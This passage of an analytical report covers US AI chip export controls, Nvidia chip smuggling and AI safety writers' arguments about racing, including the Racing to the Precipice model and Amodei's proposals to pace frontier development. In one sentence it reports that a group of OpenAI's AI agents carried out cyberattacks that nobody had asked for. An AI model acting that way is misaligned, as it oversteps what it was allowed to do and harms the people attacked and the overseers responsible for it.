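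Mueller generalises from this, arguing that Washington can't make compute a chokepoint without "dragging ever-expanding parts of the digital economy into the controls". The record so far fits his description. Washington restricted chips and chipmaking tools in 2022, closed loopholes in 2023 and added foreign data centres in 2026. But rules can keep expanding and still work. Tax law keeps expanding to catch people who avoid it, and governments still collect taxes. Mueller would need to show that each extension does more harm than good.

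He also cites China's $47 billion Big Fund III, a state semiconductor fund launched in May 2024, as evidence that Beijing is determined to become self-sufficient. The fund came before all of Trump's reversals, so selling the H20 and H200 might not have changed Beijing's mind. That supports his claim that chokepoints don't last, but it weakens the claim that American controls are what push China towards its own chips.

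The Malaysian data centres are also relevant to Goodrich's prediction about DeepSeek. If leading Chinese companies could get enough good chips at home, they would have much less reason to rent American ones abroad. Their demand suggests that the controls hurt, though the companies' ability to rent the chips shows how incomplete the controls were. The demand doesn't prove an outright shortage in China, because the companies may have preferred Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. AEI's *The Biggest Casualty of the Nvidia Scandal Is China* (2026) also treats Nvidia as important to Chinese technology companies, and says their most important question is whether Huang's support for China's AI ambitions returns now that he has his job back.

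### Smuggling and the Senate hearing

Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November and returned after eleven days. The affair drew more attention to Megaspeed, a company central to questions about how Nvidia's chips reached Chinese users. Tian (2026) argues in *Nvidia degrades U.S. national security as Chinese military snags its chips* that the security case against Nvidia is serious even without Megaspeed, and that official endorsements can't make it go away. Public Citizen's *TIMELINE* blames the government, accusing Lutnick's Commerce Department of mishandling the smuggling scandal.

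On 3 December 2026 Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, December 2026). He also said Nvidia had complied with the export controls. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company (Newsweek, *Jensen Huang hearing*, December 2026).

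The admission left questions unanswered, which McGuire examines in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* Senators wanted to know how the chips might have reached China and how many there were. A few thousand smuggled chips could help a military laboratory but would do little for a company training the largest models, while hundreds of thousands would mean that the controls had largely failed. Nearly two years earlier, CSIS had made stopping large-scale smuggling a condition of success, and the US government still can't say publicly whether it has met that condition.

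Smuggled chips, licensed H200s and rented computing time are also different problems. Smuggling calls for better enforcement, licensing H200s is a decision the president can reverse, and renting computing time was legal until Washington changed the rules. An article that describes all three as China "getting" American chips makes the policy look easier to evade, or Nvidia look guiltier, than it is.

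### Changes since 2024

Iyengar's known words from 2025 and 2026 don't show that he became more or less convinced of the race framing. In 2023 he quoted Kilcrease on how little the updated controls had changed, and gave his own assessment of the chip companies' public calm. His 2025 posts on Nvidia and trade consist of other people's words, but posts are short, and his articles may contain as much of his own judgement as before.

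The 2024 article on the Geneva talks described two governments that each wanted to dominate future technology. The August 2026 newsletter described China advancing while Washington didn't know what to do. If Iyengar wrote both, he may have moved from describing what the governments wanted to describing how poorly one of them was doing. American policy had become much less consistent, which is enough to explain the change.

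Both texts treat the two governments as the main actors and their rivalry as a fact, and neither defines winning. No one known to have spoken to Iyengar in 2025 or 2026 rejects the race itself. The closest *Foreign Policy* came to that objection was in Palmer's column.

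## What AI safety and governance writers say about racing

Most officials and executives in the dispute over chip sales disagree about how the United States can stay ahead. Writers on AI safety and governance are more concerned with how competition affects the care developers take. They don't agree on policy, and some want the same chip controls as the people most worried about China.

### A model of teams that trade safety for speed

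*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the worry mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which covers things like talent and money, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winning team's s is the probability that its AI succeeds rather than causing a disaster.

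A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 it doesn't care who builds the AI, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is large, the winner depends mostly on capability, and skimping on safety gives a team little advantage.

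If two teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, each has an even chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety level, s, by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, because the AI works with probability s and the team prefers its own success to a rival's by e. The cut also adds a 0.01 chance of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, an expected loss of 0.005. The team stops cutting safety when the expected gain equals this loss, at s = µ/(2e), with a maximum of 1.

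With µ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5. Starting from full safety, a team that cuts safety by 0.01 gains 0.01 and loses 0.005, so both teams start cutting. The gain shrinks as they cut further, because winning is worth less when the AI is more likely to fail, and at s = 0.5 it equals the loss. The chance of disaster is then 50 percent, though neither team wants one. With e = 0.5, the first cut gains only 0.005, which gives neither team a reason to make it, so both choose s = 1 and there is no risk.

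That happy result depends on ignorance. The paper also covers teams that know their own capability and teams that know everyone's. With two teams and µ = 1, its formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks with safety, and a leader that can see a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead. Adding more teams also raises the risk of disaster in most cases. Five teams with no information and an enmity of 1 would face an 80 percent chance of disaster.

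The model leaves out a great deal. Each team chooses once, so nobody learns from a small accident before a large one. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a disaster hurts every competitor equally in the model. Precautions always slow a team down, although in practice a more reliable product may sell better. There are no regulators, and coming second has no value to a team beyond how it feels about the winner. The percentages are therefore not forecasts, and the model is more useful for showing which changes raise or lower the risk.

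Later models differ on whether fear of a catastrophe would restrain the competitors. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), competitors race just as they would without the risk, however large the catastrophe. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Much depends on whether a country thinks its own restraint would change what its rival does, because holding back gives little protection from a shared disaster if the rival will build the system anyway.

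### How talk of a race can raise the danger

In the model's terms, race framing can increase enmity. In an essay against AI safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". Someone who believes this has an enmity of about 1 or more and should accept a lot of risk to win.

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the risks of both the race narrative and an actual race, including cutting corners on safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict. They also looked for other ways to describe the rush to build AI that might encourage cooperation.

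By 2025 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, was calling the idea of a race towards decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage, apparently his, according to which the stronger versions of the race narrative come almost entirely from the West and the race to AGI that does exist is mainly among American companies.

Transformer drew on a study by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues to trace how technology companies used China as an argument in Washington. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company needed billions of dollars in government funding to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The next year, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind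 Chinese competitors. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models, said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's submission on Trump's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including to argue for looser copyright rules for training data.

Lawfare describes a similar campaign for a moratorium on state AI laws, in which a technology lobbyist said that a "fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down".

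This is good evidence that companies found the argument useful, but it doesn't show that the argument is false, because a company can profit from a true warning. The people tracing this influence also have connections. Transformer discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded RAND and CSET, two institutions that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking on chips.

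The claim that talk of a race creates one needs evidence that Beijing reacts to the talk. Transformer reports a suggestive example. The AI Action Plan came out while Samm Sacks, a researcher at New America, was at a conference in Shanghai. A Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. American rhetoric could plausibly weaken Chinese caution in this way, but this is one person's account.

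In 2024, a US congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, which is what Altman had accused China of having. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the recommendation as a sign that the race narrative has taken hold in the United States.

### Whether there is one race

The sceptics' best evidence is China's plans. Its AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive statement of its national AI strategy, is mostly about spreading AI through industry and mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, according to Transformer. The government has also made no concerted move to centralise compute, which a serious state programme to build AGI by scaling up models would need. Zhipu AI, one of China's leading developers, had raised around $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had invested $13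 billion in OpenAI.

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, sees Chinese developers as running races of their own, a view reflected in the title of Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. Kahl and Mitre's count of races is consistent with this view. James Palmer made a different objection in *Foreign Policy*. He accepted that there was a technology race but not that AI was important in it.

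Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* argues that neither country can achieve true dominance in technology. One reason, according to Lawfare, is that knowledge about AI leaks. Rivals can copy methods or distil a model by training a cheaper one on its answers, so a lead built on ideas may not last long.

China could still push for AGI later. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build it, and China's latest five-year plan includes exploring ways to develop general AI. Rendall and colleagues say only that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". If Beijing changed its mind, the change might not appear in public plans for some time.

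Another group of critics would oppose racing even against a determined rival. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that people can be racing even when going fast doesn't serve their interests, in which case the situation isn't really a race. Her title suggests a prize that harms whoever brings it home. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the racers' own assumptions that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. On those assumptions, a state about to fall permanently behind has a strong reason to attack first. They add that a rushed project is more likely to lose control of what it builds.

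Rendall and colleagues add that military AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could misjudge the balance of power and both go to war expecting to win. Not knowing a rival's strength can therefore make war more likely, though it may also reduce the temptation to skimp on safety, which is the danger *Racing to the Precipice* addresses. The risk of war conflicts with a simple reading of that paper, in which ignorance is safest.

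### The safety case for an American lead

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, takes the danger of losing control of AI seriously and still wants to deny China chips. In a January essay quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), he wrote that China was "several years behind" the United States in producing frontier chips in quantity. He expected powerful AI to arrive in those years, so he saw no reason to give China's AI industry "a giant boost" during that critical period.

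In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on developers in September to improve their models more slowly. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks. He had since changed his mind because AI was speeding up its own development and a group of OpenAI's AI agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He argued that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the chance that something goes seriously wrong.

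A large enough lead makes a slowdown possible. A country three years ahead can spend a year on testing and still be in front, while a country three months ahead can't. The argument doesn't depend on trusting Beijing. It is also a response to people who want the United States to slow down regardless of its lead, since doing so could leave the most powerful systems to a less careful developer or an authoritarian government.

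*Racing to the Precipice* supports part of this. In its model, when every team's capability is known, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by its enmity, up to 1. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.2, and a lead of 0.6 gives 0.6.

But the top company's safety level depends on its lead over its nearest rival. Suppose the top American company is 0.1 ahead of another American company and 0.5 ahead of the best Chinese one. If chip controls increase the lead over China to 0.7, the top company's safety level stays at 0.1, because its lead over the other American company hasn't changed. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about who is racing, chip controls alone would do little for safety.

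Amodei's plan does address this. It has three steps:

1. Outside evaluators work inside each company and check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

If the second step worked, China would become the nearest rival and the chip controls would start to provide usable time. Amodei concedes that some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support. Anthropic has committed to the first step, which is easier for one company to take alone.

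As a third step, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants Washington to work with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls". The problem here is that Chinese negotiators went to Geneva in 2024 wanting those controls lifted, and the talks achieved little. But the White House has since moved towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, so some cooperation seems possible while controls remain.

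Amodei also has a commercial interest in controls, which hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so his case for them calls for the same caution as Nvidia's case for selling. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) says Anthropic's warning should be taken seriously but not used as cover for entrenching American labs or escalating the rivalry with Beijing.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines a racer as an actor that avoids slowing its own frontier development and tries to slow its competitors'. Amodei now rejects the first part of this approach but keeps the second. Beijing probably wouldn't notice the difference, because the part he keeps is the one aimed at China.

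### Counting and withholding chips

Compute governance means using control over chips and data centres to monitor, limit or steer AI development. This approach is attractive because chips are easier to control than the other things a developer needs. Anyone with access to a model's files can copy them, and researchers take ideas with them when they change jobs. Chips are physical goods made in a handful of factories, and a large data centre is hard to hide because it needs a building and a lot of electricity.

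A government can therefore estimate how much compute a country has. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, the chip-policy specialist Chris McGuire reduces the comparison to the number and quality of AI chips each side can make. If, hypothetically, China made a third as many chips as the United States and each was a third as powerful, it would produce a ninth as much computing power each year. That combined gap is much harder to close than either gap alone suggests. It is the best reason to think a lead in chips could outlast a lead in ideas, and people who consider an American lead vital rely heavily on this argument.

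Governments can restrict compute to keep chips from a rival, as export controls do, or to make AI development safer. A safety agreement could limit how much compute anyone uses for a single model, with inspectors checking the data centres. Two countries that don't trust each other might accept such a limit more readily than a promise to build AI carefully, because inspectors can measure compute.

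A chip count shows what a country could train, not what it is training, and efficiency gains like DeepSeek's make it a less reliable guide. Withholding chips may also make later counting harder. McGuire says regulations have split production into two systems, with Chinese AI chips now designed and made in China. Washington can track and withhold the chips its own system produces, but it would need Beijing's consent to do the same with chips from the Chinese system, whose share will grow if Chinese factories improve.

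### Iyengar's reporting beside these arguments

The comparison below uses only what is known of Iyengar's work. It includes the opening of the 2024 article on the Geneva talks and the August 2026 newsletter summary, though he may not have written either one.

| | Iyengar's known work | The case for a US lead | The case against racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is racing? | The American and Chinese governments | Democracies and autocracies, but also companies | Mostly American companies |
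| What is the prize? | Dominating future technologies and shaping the rules | Powerful AI before authoritarian states have it | Possibly nothing worth winning |
| What is the main danger? | Chatbot failures in one article, Chinese advances in the newsletter | Losing control of AI, or an autocracy getting it first | War and loss of control |
| What are chip controls for? | No purpose given in his own words | Keeping a lead while developers slow down | Little use if the race is among American companies |

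Iyengar differs most from AI safety and governance writers on the main danger. Iyengar's article on red teaming is about chatbots that are easy to trick, and the newsletter item is about rivalry with China. Armstrong and colleagues connect the two subjects because, in their model, rivalry makes developers careless. Amodei also connects them, warning that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. None of Iyengar's known work makes this connection, though an article known only by its headline might.

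Iyengar's focus on governments is natural for a reporter on international politics, and it is right for export controls, because governments write those rules. It works less well for safety, because a company usually decides whether to release a model early, and its closest competitor may be a few miles away in San Francisco.

The Geneva article's view of the prize is closer to the officials' than to the safety writers'. The known part of the article doesn't address whether the winner could control what it had built, which is the question Grace would start with.

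The right test of chip controls also depends on their purpose. Iyengar's 2023 article on the tightened rules covered how much they changed and how worried the chip companies seemed, which are sensible questions about a trade restriction. Someone persuaded by Amodei would also want to know how many months the rules had added to the American lead, and whether any company had used that time for safety work.
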